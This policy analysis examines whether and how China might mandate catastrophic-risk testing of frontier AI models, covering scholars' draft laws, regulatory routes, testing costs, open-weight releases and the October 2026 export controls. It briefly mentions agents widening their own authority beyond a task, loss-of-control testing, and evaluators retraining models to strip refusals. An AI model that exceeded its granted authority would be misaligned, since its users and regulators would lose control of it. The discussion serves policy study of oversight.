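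The public debate about an AI law is also mostly about problems other than catastrophic risk. 钟's article deals with training data, copyright, labelling and a company that turned departed employees into digital workers. In a September essay in the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, the law professor Zou Xuegeng uses face-swapping and voice-cloning fraud to illustrate the dangers of AI (*Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translated by Cowhig, 2026). Lawmakers who respond to this debate could pass an ambitious law that does not address catastrophic risks such as pathogens.

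### What the scholars' drafts would require

Four groups of legal scholars have published their own drafts of an AI law. The table shows which systems each draft singles out and what it would require.

| Draft | What it singles out | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), 2023 | Items on a "negative list"; foundation models | A permit before development or release; a yearly report on each foundation model by a mostly external body |
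| China University of Political Science and Law, 2024 | "Critical AI", which includes foundation models above a set size | Special requirements, with exemptions for open-source AI |
| Nanjing University, April 2026 | Prohibited uses and high-risk activities | Separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users |
| Zhejiang University, autumn 2026 | High-impact tasks; AI agents | Assessment of each version for its purpose and setting; limits on what an agent may do |

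None of the four groups specifies a test for weapons knowledge or hacking ability. The CASS draft would be the easiest to adapt. A regulator could put models above a certain capability on the negative list and require a dangerous-capability evaluation before granting a permit. Because the permit also covers development, it would apply to models that a company uses only internally, which the filing system does not cover. The draft does not specify what belongs on the list or how officials would compile it, so the same mechanism could just as easily be used to control news apps.

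The CASS draft would also require foundation model developers to produce a yearly "social responsibility report". A developer that releases a new model every few months could release several between reports, and the title suggests the report would cover jobs and the environment as much as cyberattacks. The requirement for mostly external reviewers is better, since the current filing process lets companies assess their own models.

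The Nanjing group instead wrote a "basic law" of only 13 pages. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants three separate statutes to go with it, on risk regulation, innovation and government use of AI. The draft prohibits using AI for terrorism or to harm national security, but terrorism is already illegal, and a ban on a use doesn't require a developer to check what its model can do. The high-risk category includes systems whose capacity for mass dissemination, deep synthesis or "social mobilization" could cause systemic risk. These are largely the CAC's traditional concerns about information. A catastrophic-risk test would fit better in Chen's proposed risk statute, which would also have to go through the legislature.

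The Zhejiang draft has the most detailed assessment. Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reports that the team cut it from 174 articles to 99 after five rounds of revision, visits to more than 20 companies and discussions with ministries. The assessor would rate three things:

- what the system can carry out by itself, on four levels from assisting a person to acting autonomously
- how reliable its judgement is, also on four levels, considering accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and whether a person can take over
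- how much the task matters, on three levels, with anything that affects life, health or public safety presumed to be high-impact

Under the theory Sun Xiaoxia presented, an AI system may do a task if the three ratings match. Sun argues that risk comes from a mismatch between the ratings, not from how powerful the system is. For example, a system that reads routine medical scans well might still be a bad choice for diagnosing rare diseases, but a hospital could safely give it simpler work.

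The Zhejiang assessment screens for AI that does its job badly. This is a sensible approach to accidents, but the danger in catastrophic misuse comes from AI that does its job well. Suppose a model reliably helps scientists work out why a virus won't grow in a laboratory. The assessor would find a capable system, sound judgement and a suitable high-impact task, and approve it. A terrorist with the same problem would value the model for the same reasons, and wouldn't tell the assessor about the task.

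Two features of the assessment would still be useful. It applies to a particular version of a system and has to be repeated when the system or the task changes, which would close a large gap in the filing system. It also covers whether a system stays within its limits and whether people can take over, both of which bear on loss of control. Sun acknowledged that the team still had to work out how to test the reliability of a system's judgement and how large a gap counts as a mismatch, which are the hard parts.

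On 7 November, weeks after the first version, the group released version 2.0, which adds rules for AI agents. *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026) reports that the rules cover authorisation, access to other companies' apps and liability. The user must be able to set an agent's purpose, powers and time limit. According to Cowhig's translation in *PRC National People's Congress Gathers Inputs for 2027 AI Law Draft* (2026), an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants may not order the meal. It also may not widen its own authority by reinterpreting the task or calling other tools. A regulator could test whether agents obey such limits, and the results would provide some evidence about loss of control, though at much lower stakes.

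The groups also differ on what should happen to a developer that doesn't meet their requirements. Under the CASS draft, a developer without a permit could not go ahead. Zhou Hui, who led the CASS team, has since proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous AI under strict conditions. This is the strongest power that any of the drafters has suggested, but Zhou presents it as a further step after a comprehensive law, and he admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether such a law is needed. The power would be of limited use without tests, because the State Council would need evidence that the conditions for a suspension had been met. The Zhejiang team has not yet decided how its assessments would affect a company's liability.

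According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), scholars said that the Zhejiang draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. A mandatory catastrophic-risk evaluation would add another procedure, but officials might win companies over by exempting most of them and simplifying the existing filing.

### Relying on researchers to speak up

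Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped write the China University of Political Science and Law draft, described China's current system as relying on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government rather than on regular red teaming.

This arrangement has some merit, because researchers see a model before anyone else does and the Chinese government can act on a phone call. But for a warning to get through, a researcher must notice the danger and tell a manager, the company must tell the government, and an official must understand the message. If each of these four steps works 80% of the time, a warning gets through about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Regular testing mainly improves the first step, since a researcher can't report a capability that nobody has looked for.

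The manager may also have a launch planned for next week. An employee who goes around the manager risks their career, so a system that depends on reporting needs strong protection for whistleblowers. California's frontier AI law includes such protection.

### Four routes to a binding test

The government could introduce a test in four main ways. The times in the table are estimates based on earlier rules and assume officials have already decided to act.

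| Route | Steps | Likely time | Precedent | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Government draft; usually two or three readings; detailed rules from ministries | Two years or more until testing starts | Privacy law: 16 years from scholars' draft to law | Published drafts and final text |
| Amended Interim Measures | The CAC and partner agencies publish a draft, take comments and issue the final text | Four months to a year | Original measures: three months from draft to final text | Draft and final text |
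| Mandatory standard | Project approval, drafting, comments, technical review and final approval | 18 months to two years | Labelling; AI agents, now in drafting | Project notice, draft and final text |
| Unpublished instruction | The CAC tells reviewers what to ask and developers what to submit | Weeks to a few months | The growth of the generative AI filing | Very little |

To see how the routes might work together, suppose criminals use a modified Chinese open-weight model to shut down hospitals in several provinces in March 2027. In April, the CAC could call the ten or so leading developers and tell them to submit hacking test results with their next filing. It could publish draft amendments to its measures in May and finalize them by September. If the government approved work on a mandatory standard in June, with the same 18-month timetable as the agent standard, the standard would be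 ready in December 2028. If an AI bill reached the Standing Committee in August 2027, the two recent examples suggest it would pass between November 2027 and July 2028, and the ministries would then need time to write detailed rules.

A statute would be the strongest option because it could give regulators the power to license models, impose large fines and oversee models that are never released to the public. Even a short basic law like Nanjing's could contain one article that lets the State Council require a permit for the most capable models. But lawmakers would have to agree on that article while also arguing about copyright, liability and jobs.

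Amending the Interim Measures would be much faster, and calling them "Interim" in 2023 left room for a revision. But the measures regulate public services, so besides changing the list of tests, the CAC would need to extend them to the release of model weights. A departmental rule is also a weak legal basis for a new licence. The CAC might prefer to write a separate rule for frontier models, since it has usually regulated new technologies one at a time. That would involve about the same steps and timing as an amendment.

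A mandatory standard could define the test precisely, but someone must first decide which models need testing. Relying on the standard alone would also be slow, because a developer might release several generations of models between the project notice and the final text. The drafters would do better to set the procedure in the standard and let approved testers update the tasks.

An unpublished instruction is the option officials could use immediately. A developer that ignored it might not get its filing approved, so in practice it could matter as much as a published rule. It would still not be a binding requirement, and it would work badly for a company that publishes weights without launching a service, because officials would have no filing to refuse.

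Outsiders could look for indirect signs of such an instruction. Law firms might add new questions to their filing guides, companies might start hiring biologists for their compliance teams, or several developers might delay releases at the same time without explanation. None of these would prove much alone. The absence of such signs would also be weak evidence, because the companies would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

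### Requiring companies to write safety policies

Regulators could also begin with a duty that is easier to meet than passing a test. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* proposes that Beijing require developers to have frontier safety policies. China's emergency system already has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. The policies would cover the first two phases for AI.

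This proposal suits Chinese regulators because they would not need to agree on a national pass mark immediately, they already collect safety documents from developers, and the CAC could send back a policy it found inadequate. However, companies could write vague policies and set thresholds that their models will never reach. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring every policy to cover the same dangers and by checking the evaluations behind each one.

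Laws elsewhere take a similar approach.

| Law | Main trigger | What developers must do | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, also above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
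| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU comes closest to a binding catastrophic-risk test. The AI Act requires the evaluations, and developers can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice, which has detailed commitments on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The requirement also applies to Chinese developers that offer the models it covers in the EU, including open-weight ones. Some of these developers may therefore have to run dangerous-capability evaluations under EU law before China requires any.

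None of the three laws makes a developer wait for government approval before releasing a model. China already requires this approval for public services, so a Chinese test attached to the filing could be stricter than any of them, but it would also be less open to public scrutiny. SB 53 relies partly on journalists, researchers and rival companies to read the published frameworks and notice when a developer breaks its commitments. If Chinese companies sent their policies only to the CAC, enforcement would depend entirely on the regulator's skill and willingness to object.

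A Chinese rule would need a lower computing threshold than California's, or a quick test of ability that brings in small but dangerous models. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. This figure comes from a common estimate that multiplies six by the number of parameters a model uses at once (37 billion for V3) and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data (14.8 trillion). Newer Chinese models use more computation, but their developers have worked hard to get more ability out of less computing power.

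## Economic evidence: whether mandatory testing would conflict with industrial policy

China could easily afford to test its most capable models. Acting on a failed test would be harder, because the government counts on open-weight releases to win users abroad, and serious testing would sometimes mean blocking a release.

### What the government wants from AI

The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through the whole economy. It targets adoption rates of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to raise the core digital industries' share of GDP to 12.5%. In their October 2025 proposals for that plan, Communist Party leaders called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. They also called for better AI laws and ethical rules.

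The AI Plus target leaves room for mandatory testing because it measures how widely people use AI, and a county hospital using last year's model counts toward it. Delaying a new flagship model by a month would barely affect the 2030 figure, but requiring a test for every small application might lower it noticeably.

The drive for self-reliance is a bigger source of tension. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks in late 2022, American export controls on advanced chips in October and OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT a month later. The hardware gap is still wide. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. China's biggest technology companies invested less than $40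 billion in AI in 2025, against $350 billion or more for America's top four. The capability gap between the two countries' models is much smaller, at four to eight months in most British and American government tests. But officials this short of chips will be wary of anything else that slows their companies down.

Local governments also subsidize AI models, which gives them an interest in the models' release. Many districts pay bonuses for filed models, and Shenzhen offers vouchers worth up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year towards the computing that companies rent to train large models.

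State support also gives the government leverage. According to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, chip controls make Chinese companies more dependent on state resources and so more inclined to follow the state's priorities. An agency that provides a developer with scarce computing power could require a dangerous-capability evaluation as a condition.

### What China gains from open weights

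Webster points out that Chinese start-ups don't have enough chips to serve all their users while training the next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware, and developers around the world improve it for free. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their products to the model, which matters because Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

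The strategy has won users. According to Cheung and Wang, downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Qwen. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company has to be open to enter the American market because people there "just don't accept your API", meaning access to a model on the company's own servers.

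Chinese scholars also see a security benefit. A ministry or bank that has the weights can run the model offline on confidential data, and no supplier can cut off its access.

Only some of these benefits depend on publication. A developer could give its weights privately to a ministry, a bank or Huawei, but it has to publish them to attract foreign start-ups, free improvements and worldwide attention. If a test stopped a public upload, China would lose those last three benefits, although its government could still use the model.

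Some large companies have managed without publishing the weights of their best models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba released the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own servers, which Webster thinks was probably a business decision, since Alibaba sells cloud computing. It resumed publishing its top weights with Qwen 3.8 and now seeks a share of the revenue when other companies host them. Start-ups such as Moonshot, which have no large cloud business, would lose more from a ban on publishing weights.

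Xi's support for open source at the World AI Conference in July does not rule out such a ban. Webster traces Xi's phrase to a 2017 plan, written before anyone was releasing large language models, and notes that Xi also called for security and controllability. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance these with open source.

### How drafts change before they become rules

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and several agencies that promote industry joined it in issuing the final version that July. The rules on AI companions went through a similar process between December 2025 and April 2026, and AI Safety in China compared the two versions.

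| Rule | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | No exemption for research | Exempts developers that do not serve the mainland public |
| Generative AI | Security assessment for every public service | Only for services able to influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Generative AI | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate |
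| Generative AI | Retrain the model within three months to stop prohibited output recurring | Retrain or take similar measures, with no fixed deadline |
| Generative AI | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | No fines of its own |
| AI companions | Covers all human-like AI | Covers only continuous emotional interaction, and exempts tutoring and productivity tools |
| AI companions | Staff must take over the conversation in an emergency such as a suicide risk | Provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
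| AI companions | One mode for minors | Several modes for different ages, and a ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors |

Seven of the eight changes eased the burden on companies. In both cases the agencies also added language about promoting the industry, and they renamed a chapter of the companion rules to put "promotion" before "regulation".

Concern about growth only partly explains the changes. No developer could guarantee that a language model's output was always true, so the 2023 drafters had to change that requirement whatever they thought about the economy. The change to the requirement to employ enough people to take over conversations is better evidence of concern about growth, because developers could have complied, but at great expense. Regulators may also ask for more in a draft than they expect to keep.

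The agencies kept the core of each rule and made the rules stricter on harm to children, which concerned them most. The AI ethics review measures also became stricter, even though MIIT led the work. The draft required institutions to set up ethics committees only "where conditions permit", and the final version dropped that condition.

If a catastrophic-risk test went through the same process, its deadlines, coverage and penalties would probably weaken first. Coverage matters most, because a research exemption like the one added in 2023 would leave out models that a developer uses only internally.

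The CAC can also protect growth by not writing a rule. When version 2.0 of TC260's framework came out, Geopolitechs observed that the agency had not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI.

### Why a test could hurt the industry

Delay is the most obvious economic drawback of mandatory testing. If a Chinese flagship model has four months before a rival overtakes it, a four-week testing delay uses up almost a quarter of its best selling period. Foreign competitors would not face the same delay unless their governments imposed one.

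The specialists needed for mandatory testing are scarcer than money. A developer's best security engineers can't build the next product while they are testing the last one for weaknesses, and few people understand both virology and language models. The need for computing power is a weaker objection to testing, because running a set of tests takes very little of it compared with training a large model.

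A broad testing rule would burden small companies most. The gardening company from the earlier sections already spends months on its filing and could not hire a biologist to test whether its chatbot can give useful information about anthrax.

The government also wants some of the abilities that a test would flag. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*, reports that in June 2026 the Chinese security company 360 unveiled two models for detecting and exploiting software flaws, as counterparts to Anthropic's Mythos. A good cyber evaluation would rate such models as dangerous because they do this well. Unless the rule allowed controlled access for defenders, officials would penalise companies for catching up with the United States.

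Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) says that the commerce ministry has led this year's talks with developers about restricting advanced models, and that the planning commission has taken part. Neither agency is mainly a safety regulator, which is another reason to expect resistance.

Finally, a test of an open-weight model has to happen before release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Regulators therefore can't soften the requirement in the usual way, by letting companies release a model first and fix problems later.

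An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little, because most people lack the hardware to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States already has better ones. This is a fair point about foreign armies but less convincing about criminals, who can rent hardware by the hour and may need only one successful attack.

### Why the conflict may be smaller than it looks

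China already requires a filing for generative AI services, and the review usually takes months. The number of approved services still more than quadrupled between the end of 2024 and October 2026. Compulsory review evidently does not stop growth, though nobody knows how many more services there would have been without it. The filing is also a poor comparison for the most important case, the release of model weights, because developers can upload weights without filing.

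Mandatory testing could be limited to very few companies. About ten Chinese developers train models near the frontier, and thousands of others build on those models. Exempting these others would remove most of the burden of testing without losing much of the protection.

Good test results might also help exports. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba have released open-weight models without presenting evaluations comparable to a competitor's, so outsiders have to trust the companies' claims that the models are safe. A hospital in Brazil choosing between two cheap models might prefer the one with published test results. Chinese developers that sell in the EU may have to produce such evidence anyway.

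I would not expect a certificate from a Chinese ministry to reassure many American buyers, though.

A Chinese safety test would carry more weight in countries that already use Chinese models, especially if an independent evaluator ran it. Zhang Huibin, a law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries that adopt China's open models will "naturally accept" its technical standards too. Such a test could spread in the same way.

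A catastrophe would also be bad for business. Webster compares the recriminations over Covid with the blame China might face if a major cyberattack were traced to one of its models.

Officials may still think waiting is cheaper. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American developers are ahead and will probably run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block Chinese releases. This works only if the Americans notice and disclose the danger, and if Chinese models do not reach it by a different path. A lag of four to eight months would also leave little time to design a test from scratch.

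### What testing would cost

The following estimate uses published figures where they exist and assumptions elsewhere. Suppose one evaluation of cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and of loss-of-control risk takes five people four weeks.

- Staff cost $3,000 per person per week, or $60,000.
- The evaluators make 1,000 long test runs at $46 each, which is UK AISI's figure for GLM-5.2, or $46,000.
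- Retraining the model to remove its refusals, expert advice and secure facilities cost another $44,000.

The total is $150,000. If each team completes 12 evaluations a year, the annual cost depends almost entirely on which models the rule covers.

| What the rule covers | Evaluations a year | Annual cost | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every service that completes the generative AI filing | 600 | $90 million | 250 |
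| Every model release by nine leading developers | 150 | $22.5 million | 63 |
| Two flagships from each of ten developers | 20 | $3 million | 8 |
| Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | 10 | $1.5 million | 4 |
| Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | 1 | $150,000 | Less than one full-time team |

The first row is the 497 approvals between January and October 2026, scaled to a full year. The second is the average from SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases since 2021, so it probably understates the current pace. The last two are guesses, because developers rarely publish their training compute.

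Testing all 150 releases would cost less than 1% of what Z.ai raised in one share sale, so money is not the main obstacle in any row. Finding 250 qualified evaluators would be very difficult, but finding eight should not be.

An evaluation adds proportionally more to the cost of a model that is cheaper to train. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, so a $150,000 evaluation would have added less than 3%. The further training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost only about $294,000, so the same evaluation would have added about 50%. Yet R1 was better at reasoning and was the model that made DeepSeek famous. Exempting cheap updates would save money but miss some of the releases that most need testing.

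A compute threshold has a similar weakness. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token would pass 10²⁶ operations only after training on about 333 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as V3. A threshold that high might cover almost no Chinese models. A lower threshold, combined with a quick capability test for models below it, would be safer.

The delay depends on when the four weeks start. If a developer can launch the hosted model immediately and has to wait only before publishing the weights, much of the delay is already normal practice. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3 and Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3, so a four-week rule would have added 17 and 14 days respectively. CAICT's voluntary tests take longer. According to ChinAI, the 2026 round had a two-month schedule, half of a four-month lead.

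A laboratory trial with novices would be much more expensive. If four of the 20 flagships did well enough on written biology tests to need one, at $1 million and four months each, the annual cost would rise from $3 million to $7 million. Those four models could lose their entire lead if they had to stay off the market during the trial. Letting the developers sell a hosted version with strict filters in the meantime would avoid most of that loss.

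### What to do with a model that fails

The treatment of open weights creates more conflict with industrial policy than all the testing costs combined. A developer whose hosted model fails an evaluation can add filters, restrict access and keep earning money. But a developer that relies on open weights loses foreign users and free improvements if the rule forbids publication. The models that fail will also tend to be the most capable, which attract the most users.

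Some Chinese scholars would accept that loss. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li to ban publishing the weights of any model that someone could use to work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Enforcing this would require a dangerous-capability evaluation, but Huang's wording on vulnerabilities is so broad that it might cover any good programming model.

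Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed three tiers of rules for open-source releases. Ordinary technology would need only a filing, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and core technology affecting national security would generally stay closed. The middle tier could include a catastrophic-risk test, but strategic technology is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that designs excellent chips may be too valuable to publish even if it would not help a terrorist.

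A developer might be able to fix a failing model. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that the company removed hacking material from the model's training data and from the simulated tasks it practised on, while preserving its general coding skills. This lowered the model's hacking score without forcing Moonshot to keep the weights private. But a developer must choose its training data months before a final test, and if it learns of a problem only then, it may have to repeat expensive training or rely on "unlearning" methods that an attacker can reverse. Testing partway through training would reduce that risk.

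The least disruptive rule would therefore cover only the most capable models, allow a hosted launch first, and let developers repair and resubmit a model that fails. It would still have to forbid publication if the repair didn't work. Industry would accept a rule without this ban much more easily, but it would do much less to prevent catastrophic misuse.

### The October export controls

The Chinese government restricts AI companies when it thinks national security is at stake. In April 2026 it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials also considered limiting funding for start-ups and treating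 the theft or leaking of AI technology as a national security offence.

Those ideas mostly protect an advantage. Theft matters for safety too, but restricting overseas access would not stop a criminal in China. The timing also suggests rivalry, since the United States had blocked foreigners' access to some of Anthropic's models on 12 June.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). They invited comments until 15 November and required companies to register certain transfers immediately, including sales of intellectual property and licences for use abroad.

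Unlike the filing system, the draft has a rule for identifying the most advanced models. The magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (南风窗, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. For agents, the thresholds include breaking a task into at least 20 steps and completing 90% of them. Chinese officials are evidently willing to write rules based on measured ability, although these measures concern a system's usefulness rather than the harm it could do.

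The commerce ministry gave safety as its first reason for the export controls. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a spokesperson said that AI for generating malicious code could endanger national security and humanity's common security if non-state or malicious groups obtained it, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. In the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), analysts give another reason, saying the catalogue must prevent core technologies from leaving the country.

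The details support both explanations, as well as a third.

| Part of the proposal | Motive it fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exporting AI that generates and mutates malware | Safety | Attackers could use it against anyone, including China |
| Restrictions on AI that helps find software flaws | Safety and advantage | It helps attackers, defenders and foreign competitors |
| Restrictions on very large or top-ranked models | Advantage | Size and rank measure value better than danger |
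| No restriction on access through apps or the developer's servers | Growth and advantage | Companies earn money abroad while the technology stays in China |
| Almost automatic licences for open-source releases | Growth | Foreigners get the technology, and can remove its safeguards |

The last row is the most revealing. The ministry promised that companies could export open-source technology almost as soon as they reported it, and technology that is already public would be exempt. An official who was mainly worried about misuse, or who mainly wanted to keep technology from foreigners, would be strictest about open weights.

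That exemption covers GLM-5.3. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that, in tests by Anthropic, the model completed a full attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A company might therefore need permission to export a mediocre tool for finding software flaws, even though anyone abroad can download GLM-5.3, which is one of the best.

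The registration requirement has not slowed open releases much so far. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the requirement began. Later that week, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a three-trillion-parameter-class model, and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. AI Safety in China described the controls as "not the end of open weight". In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply of models, but is not doing so.

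Registration could still become useful for safety. It lets a ministry ask questions before some open-weight releases, which the CAC's filing does not. The form currently covers the exporter, the item, the recipient, the purpose and the price. Officials could add a question about dangerous-capability evaluations, but they designed the form for a sale to a known customer, and a public upload has no single recipient.

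### Would a costly rule prove that Beijing is worried?

Supporters of mandatory testing sometimes argue that a rule that hurt Chinese companies would show the government's concern about catastrophic risk better than any speech. This is partly right, because leaders can easily praise safety whether or not they mean it, but they have less reason to delay their country's best models if they think the danger is imaginary.

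A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this depends on other motives. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing is seriously worried. A worried government would give speeches about AI safety 95% of the time and an unworried one 80% of the time, so hearing a speech raises the estimate only to 54%. Suppose also that a worried government would adopt a costly testing rule 30% of the time and an unworried one 5% of the time. Seeing the rule would then raise the estimate from 50% to 86%.

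An unworried government might still want the same rule for other reasons, such as keeping technology at home or gaining more control over powerful companies. If those reasons raise its chance of adopting the rule from 5% to 20%, the estimated probability that a government adopting the rule is worried rises only to 60%. The rule is then weaker evidence of worry, even though it costs the companies just as much.

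The October proposal imposes costs on developers, but a government that cared only about competing with the United States could have written most of it. A rule would be better evidence that the government cares about more than competition if it also covered models used only in China, tested whether models help users with pathogens as well as hacking, and applied to open weights, where China has the most to lose. Publishing the results would strengthen that evidence, since bad results would embarrass Chinese companies abroad.

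The absence of a rule is weaker evidence than its presence would be. With the first set of numbers, seeing no rule lowers the estimate only from 50% to 42%, because even a worried government would usually not have adopted one yet.

An unpublished instruction to developers could reduce the risk just as well as a published rule, but it would signal nothing to foreigners who don't know about it. China could describe it privately to American officials. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Americans would want evidence they could check, such as test records or a delayed release, and without it they would find a secret rule little more credible than a speech.
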